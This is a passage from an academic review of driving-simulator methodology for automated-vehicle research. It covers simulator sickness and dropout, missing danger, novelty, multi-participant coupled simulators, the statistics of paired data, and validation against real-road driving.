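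The usual explanation for simulator sickness is a conflict between the senses. The driver sees herself braking or turning, but the balance organs in her inner ear detect no movement. If this is right, a better picture could make people sicker in a fixed-base simulator, which doesn't move, because it gives a stronger impression of movement that the body doesn't feel. De Winkel and colleagues tested this by combining results from 41 studies. Sickness generally fell as the picture improved, but this benefit may disappear in fixed-base simulators. They regard this as only partial support for their hypothesis.

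Many people feel too ill to finish a simulator study. In Strelau and Deml's *Confident but incomplete* (2026), 13 of the 45 people who started driving a fixed-base simulator through suburban junctions gave up because of sickness. One more was excluded for technical reasons, which left 29 men and two women, with an average age of 23. Older people drop out more often. Matas, Nettelbeck and Burns (2015), in *Dropout during a driving simulator study*, lost 52 of 88 drivers, whose average age was 73. Headsets also cause dropout, which affects studies of virtual pedestrians. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* gives an average dropout rate of 15.6 per cent across 46 experiments. This may be too high, because it leaves out experiments that did not mention dropout, some of which may have had none.

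Dropout matters more because it isn't random. In the study by Matas and colleagues, women dropped out at about twice the rate of men, and people with a history of motion sickness at about twice the rate of those without one. *Effects of decades of physical driving on body movement and motion sickness* reports that, among 40 people who tried virtual driving, 70 per cent of the women became sick, compared with 35 per cent of the men.

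Whether the people who drop out drive differently is less clear. Matas and colleagues found no difference in mental abilities between those who dropped out and those who finished. Mullen, Weaver and colleagues (2010), in *Driving performance and susceptibility to simulator sickness*, tested older people on real roads and found that the 13 who had dropped out of a simulator session drove better than the 12 who had completed it. If this were generally true, simulator studies would make older drivers look worse than they are, but 25 people are too few to establish it.

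Dropout distorts a comparison most when one group loses more people than the other. *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance Among Mid-to-Late-Life Adults* compared 23 people who were starting to use medical marijuana with 21 who were not. In the first group, 8 people got simulator sickness and only 12 completed both simulator tests. In the second, 14 got sick and only 6 completed both. The difference in sickness rates could have been chance, but the six who finished are still not a fair sample of the original 21, because they were the ones who could tolerate the simulator.

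People who stay despite feeling ill can also distort the results. Mackrous and colleagues studied 16 drivers aged 65 or over and found that the half with stronger symptoms braked earlier, took longer to slow down and pressed the pedals more often. Over four sessions, that group's average sickness score fell from 101 to 16. It rose to 37 in the fifth, which was longer, but by then the two halves no longer differed in how they braked. Repeated sessions seem to help, but the middle three included coaching on driving, so the improvement in braking may not have come only from feeling better.

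Route design is a cheaper way to reduce simulator sickness. Bertola, Inman and Balk (2013), in *Simulator Sickness Questionnaire*, analysed nine experiments and recommended keeping turns, curves and stops to a minimum. That is difficult in studies of junctions, where drivers have to turn and stop. Knapper and colleagues kept the room at 20°C and divided their route in two so that people could rest. For *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators* (2025), a team in Delft left at least 48 hours between sessions and asked for a sickness rating every 30 seconds. Frequent ratings let an experimenter stop a session before a participant becomes really ill.

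Researchers can also screen out people who are prone to motion sickness. This spares those people discomfort, but they are still missing from the sample, just as they would be if they had dropped out. Whichever method researchers choose, they should report how many people began, who left and in which condition.

Some of the sickness people feel in a simulator would also occur on the same trip in a real car, and it belongs in the results. De Winkel and colleagues distinguish this from sickness that the simulator adds. A person who reads in an automated car may well feel ill on a real road, so a simulator in which nobody felt ill would give too favourable an impression of how passengers will spend their time.

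### No real danger

*The validity of a low cost simulator* treats the lack of danger as a question of motivation, and considers how absorbed people are in the drive and whether it is "emotionally" valid. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* cites a related concern that a simulator may show how well people can drive without predicting how they will choose to drive. It also notes that where people look for hazards in a simulator closely matches where they look on the road. The lack of danger probably affects measures of choice, such as speed, accepted gaps and the decision to look at a phone, more than measures of skill.

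People do not always drive less cautiously in a simulator, although the lack of danger might be expected to make them drive faster, accept smaller gaps and crash more. Knapper's table shows that simulator speeds can be higher or lower than road speeds, and the Daimler participants left longer headways in the simulators than on the autobahn. The lack of danger may well have made them bolder, but if so, something else outweighed it. An unusually small gap or high speed is therefore not enough to show that the lack of danger was the cause.

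Crash counts are especially hard to interpret because a virtual collision may result from recklessness, a misjudged distance, or an unfamiliar brake pedal. Researchers can cautiously compare counts between two conditions in the same simulator, but they should not convert them into a crash rate for real roads.

A comparison of truck drivers shows how difficult it is to separate these causes. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* (Hanowski, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) reports on 65 trainees at a college in Delaware who had never driven a large articulated truck on the road. Of these, 33 trained in real trucks, and the other 32 did 58 per cent of their practice driving in a simulator. According to the FMCSA, the American truck safety agency that sponsored the research, the simulator had a 225-degree view and a cab that could move in three ways. All the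 trainees took the same driving test in a real truck and in the simulator.

The trainees strayed out of their lane an average of 0.19 times a minute on the road and 0.48 times a minute in the simulator, about 2.5 times as often. But one driver strayed 7.56 times a minute in the simulator, while the highest rate on the road was 0.52. Without that driver, the simulator average would be about 0.36, still nearly double the road average.

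That driver also affects what the study suggests about practice. With everyone included, drivers who had trained in real trucks averaged 0.49 departures a minute in the simulator, and those who had trained mostly in the simulator averaged 0.47. Without the extreme driver, the second group's average falls to about 0.23, close to its 0.21 on the road. Leaving out the worst driver in the first group lowers that group's average only to about 0.40. Practice in the simulator may therefore have helped a good deal, but removing people after seeing their results cannot prove it.

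The lack of danger is one of several possible causes of the extra lane departures, and the experiment cannot separate them. The trainees may also have misjudged where the back of the trailer was, missed the feel of a real truck, or still been getting used to the simulator. The researchers detected departures with cameras on the real trucks and with graphics data in the simulator, and the two methods may not have been equally sensitive.

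In the reversing test, trainees who had learned in real trucks scored about 97 per cent when they reversed a real truck into parking and loading bays, but only 61 per cent in the simulator. Those who had trained mostly in the simulator scored about 97 per cent in the real truck and 80 per cent in the simulator. Trucks reverse very slowly, so fear of injury can hardly explain much of the drop. Most of it must come from difficulty in seeing and controlling the virtual truck, which may also explain many of the lane departures.

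The simulator test also predicted poorly who would do well on the road. Of the 13 items in the road test, only general handling scores correlated between simulator and truck in both groups.

Researchers sometimes put money at stake to make up for the lack of danger in a simulator. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people use Level 3 automation in a simulator over three drives. Before the second drive, they told participants that half of their pay depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount. In that drive, participants trusted the automation less, watched the road more and took over more often than in the first.

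The two drives differed in more than payment. The first took place in sunshine with automation that worked well. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car drifted towards the lane marking four times. Any of these differences could have made people more careful, and so could having already done one drive. Measuring the effect of payment would require changing only the payment.

Payments also introduce their own bias. If an experimenter rewards people for arriving early and fines them for collisions, the amounts determine how much risk is worth taking, so participants' behaviour will partly reflect those amounts. A small penalty for crashing probably helps discourage people from treating the drive as a game, but it is unlikely to make them as careful as they would be if they could damage their own car or get hurt.

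### Observation, novelty and too many events

Participants know they are being recorded, and Knapper and colleagues warn that this may lead them to drive as they think the observer would like. They might keep to the speed limit and check their mirrors more than usual. The lack of danger has the opposite effect, so the two could cancel out and produce a realistic average speed even though participants are not driving as they would on the road.

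Being observed also affects how people behave in road studies, which complicates any comparison with simulators. Klüver and colleagues put an instructor in the front seat of the real car. Knapper and colleagues used the first two kilometres of each road drive to let participants get used to being observed, without telling them, and discarded the data from that stretch. In a simulator, the experimenter can stay out of sight and speak over an intercom, but she still has to obtain consent for the recording, so she cannot remove the effect completely.

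The novelty of a simulator wears off with practice. Mackrous and colleagues began each session with a 6-kilometre practice drive, and Knapper and colleagues put about two kilometres of practice at the start of each half of their route. A fixed distance may be too short for some people, as the improvement at Daimler suggests. Letting each participant practise until their braking and lane keeping are steady would be better. The practice drive should not include the event being studied, or the first real trial will not surprise participants.

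Surprise is hard to preserve because simulator time is expensive and researchers want several measurements from each person. Strelau and Deml studied deadlocks, in which three cars arrive at a T-junction without signs and each has to give way to another. Their participants met 18 of these in 15 kilometres, an average of one every 100 seconds at the 30 km/h limit. To make the route seem natural and hide its purpose, the researchers placed ordinary junctions in between, some with traffic lights or yield signs and some with no other cars.

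Participants could still have guessed the topic, because after each deadlock they had to rate how ambiguous it had been. They could also have learned after a few encounters that it was safe to go first, because the other two cars predictably braked from 20 metres away, stopped five metres short of the junction and waited there for 5 to 10 seconds. Participants often failed to look at one of the other cars and seldom found the situation ambiguous. This could mean that the disguise worked and they were driving as usual, or that they had learned they didn't need to look.

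To check whether repetition changes behaviour, researchers can analyse the first event separately, since participants have not yet learned what usually happens. But each person then provides only one measurement. Strelau and Deml had nine versions of the deadlock and 31 participants, so an analysis of first encounters alone would have had three or four people per version. A compromise is to compare early and late encounters, which their design allows because each participant drove all nine versions once before repeating any. If behaviour changes between the two halves, the later results reflect experience in the simulator more than how people would behave on the road.

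Longer uneventful stretches between events also help people stop expecting them. Dols, Boix and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System*, point out that most simulator studies of taking back control have used isolated, sudden events. They built a 30-kilometre virtual copy of a Spanish country road on which the automation switches off in the same places as it did in a real car, so participants hand over and take back control several times because of the road. But sickness tends to build up over longer drives, as it seems to have done in the longer final session of Mackrous and colleagues.

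Repeated sessions on different days reduce novelty and sickness. They also give people more chances to learn where the hazards are, so the route and the timing of events have to change between sessions. Even then, regular participants may become more skilled at driving the simulator than ordinary drivers would be.

### Telling people that a car is automated

Participants can guess the purpose of an AV experiment more easily than that of most other experiments. Drivers who meet a driverless taxi on a real street get no briefing, but the Delft participants were told what the yellow paint meant, so they could guess that the researchers were studying how they behaved near yellow cars. Some may have driven as they thought people should near an AV, and others may have tested what it would do.

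Labelling a car as automated can change how people behave around it even when it drives exactly like the others, so the unmarked AVs in the Delft experiment were useful. If people react to the label but not to the driving style, the effect may depend on what they have been told about AVs, and it could fade as real AVs become familiar. Researchers can also mark other kinds of vehicle, such as taxis and learner drivers' cars, so that the AVs stand out less. At the end of the study, they should ask participants what they thought it was about and check whether those who guessed correctly behaved differently.

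People inside a simulated AV can trust it without any physical risk. On a real motorway, a person who stops watching the road could die if the software fails, whereas in a simulator the worst outcome is a virtual crash and some embarrassment. The instructions can make this problem worse. For *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, the experimenters told participants that the automated vehicles were 100 per cent reliable, but also told them to monitor the driving. Anyone who believed the vehicles were that reliable had little reason to monitor them.

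Instructions of this kind can affect how well people drive. According to *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, Körber and colleagues found that encouraging people to trust the automation could worsen their performance when they had to take over. Ebinger and colleagues made no promises and did not mention the system's limits. They allowed people to watch videos and told them they remained responsible for safety. This approach suits a study of how people discover the limits. For most other purposes, it is better to tell participants roughly what a buyer would learn from the manual, including what the system cannot do, and to read everyone the same text.

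High trust also occurs outside the simulator. In *Do you trust me?*, participants rode in a real car while a hidden driver imitated automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, although they had not asked about it. Some participants may also have suspected that a person was driving. In a similar study by Detjen and colleagues (2020), described by He and colleagues, 4 of 12 participants thought so, and those who did were more trusting. The lack of danger may be part of the reason people sit back and do nothing in a simulator, but they can become just as passive in a real car.

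## One participant among programmed road users

Better screens, more practice and careful instructions can make a participant's own driving more realistic, but in most experiments the other road users are still programs. Suppose a driver is joining a motorway, and a car in the nearest lane will reach the end of her slip road at the same moment she does. On a real road, she and the other driver would respond to each other. She may speed up while he eases off, or he may hold his speed until he notices that she isn't going to stop. In a typical simulator, only she can respond freely, because a programmer decided beforehand whether the other car should make room.

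Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, note that most simulator research on AVs in mixed traffic uses one human driver and programs every other vehicle. Only the human can change their mind, so there is no real negotiation. Mistakes by other people are mostly missing too. Real drivers look at their phones and misjudge gaps, whereas the other two cars in Strelau and Deml's deadlocks always stopped five metres short of the junction. A human driver who has been forced to brake may also retaliate by closing the gap next time, but a programmed car won't unless somebody programs it to.

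People also copy each other. At a workshop described in *Quo-Vadis Multi-Agent Automotive Research?* (Bazilinskyy, Walker and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave the example of pedestrians at a kerb, who may act differently depending on whether one person or several start to cross illegally. A lone participant can follow only virtual pedestrians, and the programmer decides what they do.

A simulator with one participant also can't fully capture knock-on effects. If an AV brakes sharply, the person behind brakes slightly later and perhaps harder, and so on down the line. A researcher can measure the first response in this chain, but software has to supply the rest. The Delft forecast of side-road delays likewise combined gap choices taken from people with traffic taken from a model.

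### Scripts, rules and recordings

The simplest way to fill a virtual road is with a fixed script, in which a car makes the same movement for every participant. This works well for studying how people interpret a particular movement. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* (2019), people from the Boston area tried to cross a virtual road in front of cars on set trajectories. The researchers designed some of these trajectories to defy pedestrians' expectations, and they did surprise people. Participants crossed ahead of the car in about 82 per cent of 263 attempts, and four attempts ended in a collision. The experiment could show how people interpreted a car's approach, but not how a driver would have responded to them. A script also fails when a participant does something unforeseen, such as stopping halfway across.

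Replayed recordings of real traffic have a similar weakness. The cars move exactly as they did when recorded, but they can't react to the participant. If she brakes where the original driver didn't, the recorded car behind may drive through hers.

Rule-based models do react to other traffic. The widely used Intelligent Driver Model, for example, calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. This works well enough for queues and traffic flow, so it suits a study of how AVs might affect congestion. But the basic model considers only the car ahead in the same lane, so it won't slow down for a driver still on the slip road. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, add that rule-based models do not easily reproduce how much drivers differ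 from one another. A programmer can write more rules, but Bitzer (2025) observes in *Analyzing Closed loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* that such models cannot capture behaviour outside their rules.

The alternative is to learn the behaviour from recorded traffic. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, researchers collect many situations and what the driver did in each, then train a neural network to match those actions as closely as possible. The resulting cars can show more variety than rule-based ones. However, a small error puts the car in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. A model that looks convincing for five seconds may therefore drift off course over a long drive.

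Learned models are also limited in AV research because most recordings show people driving among other people. If a researcher adds an AV to the scene, the model's prediction of how a human would respond to it is based on how humans respond to each other. But the experiment is often meant to find out whether people treat AVs differently. A learned model can provide realistic background traffic for a participant who meets an AV, but it is poor evidence of what the background drivers would do.

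### Hidden humans and recognisable machines

A researcher can also have a hidden person drive the other car from a second set of controls. In AV studies, the researcher may tell participants that this car is automated, as in a Wizard of Oz study on the road. The hidden driver can respond to anything the participant does, so this is a good way to study how believing a car is automated affects people. It cannot show how they would respond to real AV software, because a human is driving, with human reaction times. Hidden drivers also drive differently from one session to the next. Some researchers use the opposite deception and tell participants that a person is driving a programmed car. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation* calls this a reverse Wizard of Oz study.

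The reverse deception works only if the program drives like a person. Tang (2026) notes that few studies have checked whether people find simulated drivers realistic. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (Woo and Ahn, 2024) tested this by connecting two driving simulators. One driver kept to a lane while a second car, driven by either a hidden human or one of three computer models, cut in ahead. The driver in the lane then said whether the other driver had seemed human. Another 92 people answered the same question after watching videos.

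| Who drove the car that cut in | Video viewers who thought it was human | Drivers who thought it was human |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden human | 69% | 75% |
| Model optimised in advance | 74% | 62.5% |
| Model based on game theory | 63% | 62.5% |
| Rule-based model | 35% | 12.5% |

Almost a third of viewers thought the real human was a machine, so a model can be convincing without nearly every viewer taking it for a human. Viewers took two of the models for human about as often as they did the real one. The rule-based model, which kept a constant speed and cut in only when it had plenty of time, did much worse. Drivers seemed to spot it even more easily than viewers did, although few people had taken part in the driving test when Woo and Ahn reported it.

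Having only one human participant limits experiments that compare AVs with human-driven cars. In the Delft study of gap acceptance, the "human-driven" cars were also controlled by programs. The study can therefore show that people respond to a shorter following distance or to a label, but not that they treat an AV differently from a car driven by a person, which would require a second human in the simulator.

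### How coupled simulators work

In a coupled simulator, each participant has their own controls and their own view of a shared virtual scene. Each participant's computer sends out their position many times a second and receives everyone else's. The computers also need synchronised clocks. If two clocks were 0.3 seconds apart, the recordings might show a pedestrian stepping out before the car slowed when the car had actually slowed first. In the testbed that Dong and colleagues built at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a central server aligns the data from all the vehicles before passing them on.

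Messages take time to travel, so each participant sees the others where they were a moment earlier. If two cars are side by side at 10 metres per second, heading for the same gap, a delay of 0.1 seconds makes each driver see the other car one metre behind its actual position, and both may think they are ahead. Software can reduce the error by projecting the other car forward from its last known speed, but the projection will be wrong when that driver brakes or accelerates.

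Steering feel is even more sensitive to delay. To reproduce it smoothly, a simulator has to update the forces on the wheel more than 100 times a second, and sometimes as often as 1,000. *CARLAverse* (Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten, 2026) therefore uses a computer beside each participant to calculate the movement of that person's own vehicle and the forces they feel, while a central server runs the programmed traffic and keeps the scene consistent. The aim is to let a driver in one city interact with a cyclist or pedestrian in another. The paper describes the design but doesn't measure how well it performs over such distances.

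Getting two people to the same place at the same moment can be harder than connecting their computers. A programmed car can adjust its speed to meet the participant, as the AV did in the headset experiment by Broaddus and colleagues, but a second participant drives as they please. Schindler and Köster (2016), in *A Model-Based Approach for Performing Successful Multi-Driver Scenarios*, warn that some drivers won't behave as the researcher planned, so the intended situation may never arise. Researchers usually solve this by restricting what at least one person can do until the encounter begins.

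### Two drivers merging

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, used a tunnel to solve the timing problem. Nine pairs of people sat in the same room behind a screen and wore noise-cancelling headphones. Each pair saw two cars from above, on separate lanes that joined after 100 metres. For the first 50 metres, the cars drove themselves through a tunnel while the participants watched. When both cars had come out, the two people gained control at the same instant and could accelerate and brake but not steer.

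The researchers chose starting positions and speeds that would cause a collision if neither driver did anything. They told participants to keep their initial speed but avoid crashing, and explained that neither driver had right of way. The steering wheel vibrated if a driver strayed too far from the initial speed, and both drivers received a 20-second time penalty for a crash, longer than a whole trial. There were 11 starting conditions, and each pair repeated each one ten times, for a total of 990 merges.

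The cars collided in 28 of these, or just under 3 per cent. Otherwise, the starting conditions largely decided who went first. In five of the ten conditions that gave one driver an advantage, the same driver went first every time, whichever pair was driving. Each extra metre of lead at the merge point roughly tripled the odds of going first. Siebinga and colleagues advise caution about studies of recorded traffic that label drivers "rude" or "courteous" by who let whom in, because the cars' positions may explain the outcome better.

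The experiment also recorded how both drivers used their pedals, which neither a film of a motorway nor a single-participant simulator can show. In most merges without a collision, one driver sped up and the other slowed down from the start, so they had evidently formed compatible ideas in the tunnel about who should go first. Each driver held a steady level of acceleration until it no longer seemed to be working, then chose another. Many computer models of drivers instead assume that people adjust continuously to get the best result, so a participant who merges beside such a model is responding to a car that doesn't drive like a person.

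The set-up was much simpler than motorway driving. The view from above made speeds easier to judge, and there was no steering. Participants also faced the same opponent 110 times and could learn that person's habits, whereas drivers on a motorway usually meet only once.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* describes a later Delft experiment that put people in the driver's seat and added an AV. Ten pairs wore virtual-reality headsets and approached a merging lane under cruise control. Both drivers gained full control at the start of the lane. In half of each person's 40 trials, the other vehicle was an AV, whose software predicted how the human would respond and chose its movements accordingly. The researchers told participants that they would meet only each other. They gave the AVs different colours from the human-driven cars but didn't explain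 why.

Collisions occurred in 1 per cent of trials between humans and 3 per cent of trials with the AV, a difference that could have been due to chance. It was clearer that drivers looked longer at the AV, felt safe less often after meeting it and, when they were on the slip road, were less likely to merge ahead of it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of some colours drove differently. One wrote that the green car, an AV, "didn't know what he wanted to do".

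Nobody had mentioned automation, so participants were reacting to how the car drove and not to a label. The human pairs provided a baseline, which the Delft gap-acceptance study lacked. However, the colours let people remember an awkward car and change tactics when it came back, which would be harder with an unmarked AV. The results also apply to one control program, which the researchers had retuned for their simulator, so they don't show that drivers would find a Waymo equally hard to read.

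### A driver and a pedestrian

In *Who goes first?*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) connected the University of Leeds's moving-base driving simulator to its walk-in pedestrian laboratory. They recruited 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians, who read their instructions in separate rooms and never met, but each knew that the other was a real person. The researchers asked all of them to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but still wanted to stay safe.

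The driver followed an 890-metre loop of road with a speed limit of 30 mph. It had two zebra crossings, where British pedestrians have priority, and two unmarked places to cross. The pedestrian waited behind a virtual bus stop that hid the approaching car. When the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds away, the pedestrian heard a tone, stepped up to the kerb and decided whether to cross. Timing the tone this way let the researchers set the gap without controlling the car. The driver couldn't hear the tone, so they had no warning.

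Each pair did 40 trials, and the team recorded 1,279 trials in total after losing one to a technical fault. Nobody was hit, and the driver had to brake hard or swerve in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. At the zebra crossings, pedestrians always went first when the gap was 5 seconds or more. Where there were no markings, they went first a little over 80 per cent of the time even when the gap was 7 seconds. In the researchers' statistical model, a zebra crossing increased the odds of the pedestrian going first as much as adding 2.7 seconds to the gap did.

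These patterns match what people do on real streets. *Testing the validity of multi participant distributed simulation* (Kalantari, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the simulator with crossings in the same city and found good relative validity. Pedestrians who had waited longer were less likely to go first, although most earlier studies suggest that waiting makes people accept smaller gaps. The way the researchers brought the pair together may explain this difference. In Leeds, the pedestrian stood behind a bus stop until the driver came round again, whereas somebody waiting on a street usually grows impatient watching one car after another go by.

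The two participants also saw very little of each other. The driver saw the pedestrian as a cluster of 14 pink balls that followed markers on the person's body. The pedestrian saw a car with nobody at the wheel, so eye contact was impossible and the "human-driven" car looked more like a driverless one. That may not matter much for decisions based on speed and distance, but a researcher couldn't use this set-up to find out whether pedestrians miss seeing the driver's face when they meet an AV.

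### The statistics of pairs

When two people interact, the behaviour of one affects the other, so their results are not independent. If a cautious driver slows early, the pedestrian will probably cross early too. Counting their results as separate evidence makes the findings look more certain than they are.

A standard formula corrects for this. If *n* people take part in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between members of the same group, they carry as much information about an average as this many independent people:

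n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Twenty pairs with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair give as much information as about 27 independent people, or 40 / (1 + 0.5). Matching 40 independent people would take 30 pairs. Larger groups lose more information, because each person's results are correlated with those of several others.

| Correlation within the group | 40 people in pairs | 40 people in groups of four |
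|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 23 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |

Repeated trials raise the same problem. In the Leeds experiment, differences between pairs accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in who went first that the model's factors left unexplained. If *m* is the 40 trials that each pair did and *r* is 0.43, the 1,279 trials carry roughly as much information as 72 trials, each by a different pair. This matters most for anything that stays fixed within a pair, such as personality. Kalantari and colleagues found that pedestrians went first more often when they scored lower than their driver for sensation seeking, the appetite for new and intense experiences. This finding is the opposite of what one might expect and is based on only 32 pairs, so it needs repeating.

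The effect of the time gap is much more reliable, because every pair met all five gaps and can be compared with itself. The formula would be too pessimistic for this effect.

Some measures describe the pair rather than either driver. In a merge without a collision, one driver goes first, so if the left driver goes first in 60 per cent of trials, the right driver does so in the other 40 per cent. Entering both results would double the data set without adding information. Siebinga and colleagues entered each merge once, from the left driver's side. Like the Leeds team, they used a mixed-effects model, which gives each pair its own baseline and estimates the effects of speed or distance relative to that baseline.

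A baseline for each pair cannot show whether one driver was pushy or the other timid. To find out, researchers have to match each driver with different opponents. Four people can form six pairs, and a driver who goes first against all three opponents is probably pushy. Siebinga and colleagues recommend random pairing among more than two drivers, which would also stop them from getting used to one opponent.

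### Why most studies still use one participant

Difficulty seems to deter researchers from running studies with several participants more than lack of interest does. Bazilinskyy and colleagues held their workshop for 15 people at a 2024 conference on vehicle interfaces and collected 19 questionnaires around the same event. None of the respondents regularly ran such studies, and nearly half had never run one. About three quarters saw the complexity of designing, running and analysing them as a barrier. Asked what they would need, eight mentioned suitable technology and four mentioned expertise in methods or theory. Many respondents had signed up for a workshop on the subject, so researchers in general may have even less experience.

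Simulators tend to hold only one participant partly for historical reasons. According to *Simulation for All* (Azimi and Tavakoli, 2025), separate disciplines built simulators for drivers, pedestrians and cyclists, often with commercial software that laboratories could not easily change. Connecting them takes programming skills that many research groups lack. Azimi and Tavakoli have published instructions and code for a system that holds a driver, a pedestrian on a treadmill, a cyclist and a public-transport passenger. This system is unusually large. Rebling and colleagues list seven coupled systems built on other software, and five of them hold only two participants.

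New testbeds are lowering some of these barriers. The Tsinghua testbed lets several people drive in a line with AVs, using simulators of different quality, so researchers can watch braking spread from one human driver to the next. Some of the vehicles are one-fourteenth-scale physical models on a miniature road, and participants can drive them remotely using a camera view.

Better software won't solve the practical problems of recruiting people in groups. If one person doesn't turn up or gets sick, the session is wasted for everyone else in the group. At the dropout rate in Strelau and Deml's experiment, 13 drivers in 45, only about half of pairs and a quarter of groups of four would finish.

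One participant is enough for some questions. When a child runs out from behind a parked van, the driver starts to brake before the child could respond to her, so a scripted child works as well as one controlled by a person, and arguably better, because every participant faces the same event. The same applies to the first moments after a take-over request. One participant is also enough to compare two external displays, the lights or symbols that tell people outside an AV what it will do. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) suggests leaving other traffic out of such a study, or letting participants meet the AV only after the other vehicles have gone, unless the aim is to see how the display works in a realistic street.

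A programmed AV isn't necessarily a compromise, since a real AV runs on a program too, but the two programs are seldom alike. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation* points out that most simulator studies of drivers have used AVs with simple preset behaviour that doesn't respond to the participant. For questions about how one person deals with one AV, replacing that behaviour with realistic control software would probably improve the experiment more than adding a second participant.

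## Testing a simulator against real driving

Linking several drivers together, or giving a virtual AV realistic control software, does not show whether people drive in a simulator as they would on a real road. To find out, researchers have to measure the same behaviour in both places, and few have done so. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, found 44 studies that directly compared driving in a simulator with driving a real vehicle on the road. According to Bu and colleagues, the reviewers had found 21,312 English-language publications on driving simulation, so only about one in 500 was a validation study.

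In about half of the 44 studies, the simulator achieved absolute or relative validity, and in about a third it did not. Some simulators were valid for one measure but not another, and more realistic simulators were not consistently more valid. These figures don't give the odds that a particular laboratory's simulator is valid, because the studies measured different things, compared the simulator with different kinds of real driving, and may not have been equally strict. Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing driving simulator validity*, found that validation studies vary widely in their statistical methods, and discussed the drawbacks of relying on ordinary significance tests.

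### Designing the comparison

A validation study should test the behaviour that the later experiment will measure. If the experiment measures how closely people follow an AV, the researcher needs to validate time headway on roads where drivers choose their own headway. Showing that people drive at realistic speeds would not be enough. Knapper and colleagues wanted to know how distraction affects speed, so they analysed only straight stretches where drivers could choose their speed freely.

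The next step is to find a real road where the behaviour occurs and rebuild it in the simulator. Knapper and colleagues copied a route around The Hague, including its layout and road signs. They left out bus lanes and street names, and lowered the traffic lights so that drivers could see them on the screens. In research for the U.S. Department of Transportation, the amount of detail in the virtual road often influenced drivers more than whether they used a small simulator or the very large one at the University of Iowa.

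The researcher then has to decide whether to have the same people drive in both settings. If they do, differences between people largely cancel out and the study needs far fewer participants. But whatever people learn in the first setting may affect how they drive in the second, so half should start in each. Knapper and colleagues couldn't arrange this because their road drives belonged to a larger European project, and only 4 of 16 participants started in the simulator. To stop people from recognising the route immediately, the team made the first two kilometres of the simulated route different from the real road.

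Researchers who test a simulator against passing traffic are comparing two different groups of drivers. For *Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads* (2008), Bella measured speeds at 11 sites on a road near Rome and had 40 people drive a virtual copy of it. Passing drivers may know the road better than the volunteers do, and a researcher could mistake the resulting difference in speed for an error in the simulator.

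Instructions, tasks and traffic should match as closely as possible in the simulator and on the road. Knapper and colleagues programmed light daytime traffic, because their road drives had started between 9.30 and 15.00, and removed traffic jams, roadworks and refuelling stops from the road data. Some mismatches remained. Two observers rode in the real car, and participants made a hands-free phone call on the road but held the phone in the simulator. On the road, everyone used a navigation system on the first drive and a paper map on the second, whereas in the simulator the order varied. If people drove faster with the map on the road, it may have been because they knew the route better by then.

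Before collecting data, the researcher should also set the margin, the largest acceptable difference between simulator and road. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that there is no universal rule for choosing it, because the right margin depends on the consequences of acting on the result. If the simulator data will be used in a traffic forecast, the researcher can run the traffic model with slightly different critical gaps to see how large an error would change the conclusion.

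If the aim is to compare two conditions, the margin must be smaller than the effect under study. Otherwise, a simulator can pass while showing no effect, or even a reversed one, as simulator D did in the earlier table of critical gaps. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) demonstrated this problem in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, using language models that imitate participants in survey experiments. GPT-4 predicted 58 of 156 experimental effects closely enough to pass an equivalence test, but predicting "no effect" every time would also have passed on 42 of those 58.

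When the margin applies to each condition separately, it should be less than half the effect. The simulator's value could be almost a full margin too high in one condition and almost a full margin too low in the other, so the difference between the conditions could be wrong by nearly twice the margin.

### Why validity belongs to a measure and a task

Knapper and colleagues also compared driving without a distracting task in the simulator and in two drives on the road. All figures are in km/h, and the variation is a standard deviation.

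| | Real car, first and second drive | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed in town | 44.3 and 45.2 | 51.6 |
| Average speed on the motorway | 101.1 and 100.9 | 104.3 |
| Variation in speed in town | 5.6 and 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Variation in speed on the motorway | 3.2 and 3.2 | 5.1 |

The same people in the same simulator drove about 7 km/h too fast in town and about 3 km/h too fast on the motorway. The amount their speed varied was realistic only in town. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from a description of the equipment, and no single verdict on the simulator would cover all four rows.

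Simulators may reproduce where people look less well than how they drive. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), the review by Wynne and colleagues found only non-valid results for measures of gaze, however sophisticated the simulator. But Bu and colleagues cite a study by Hammel and others in which drivers scanned the road similarly in a fixed-base simulator and a real car.

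Validity doesn't transfer from one task to another partly because driving consists of many fairly separate skills. Groeger and Murphy (2020), in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, had 30 people perform seven tasks in each of two simulators. The tasks included following a car, changing lane and avoiding a pedestrian. Performance on one task was a poor predictor of performance on another. The participants also drove for half an hour on real roads with a professional assessor, and slightly more than half would have failed the Irish driving test.

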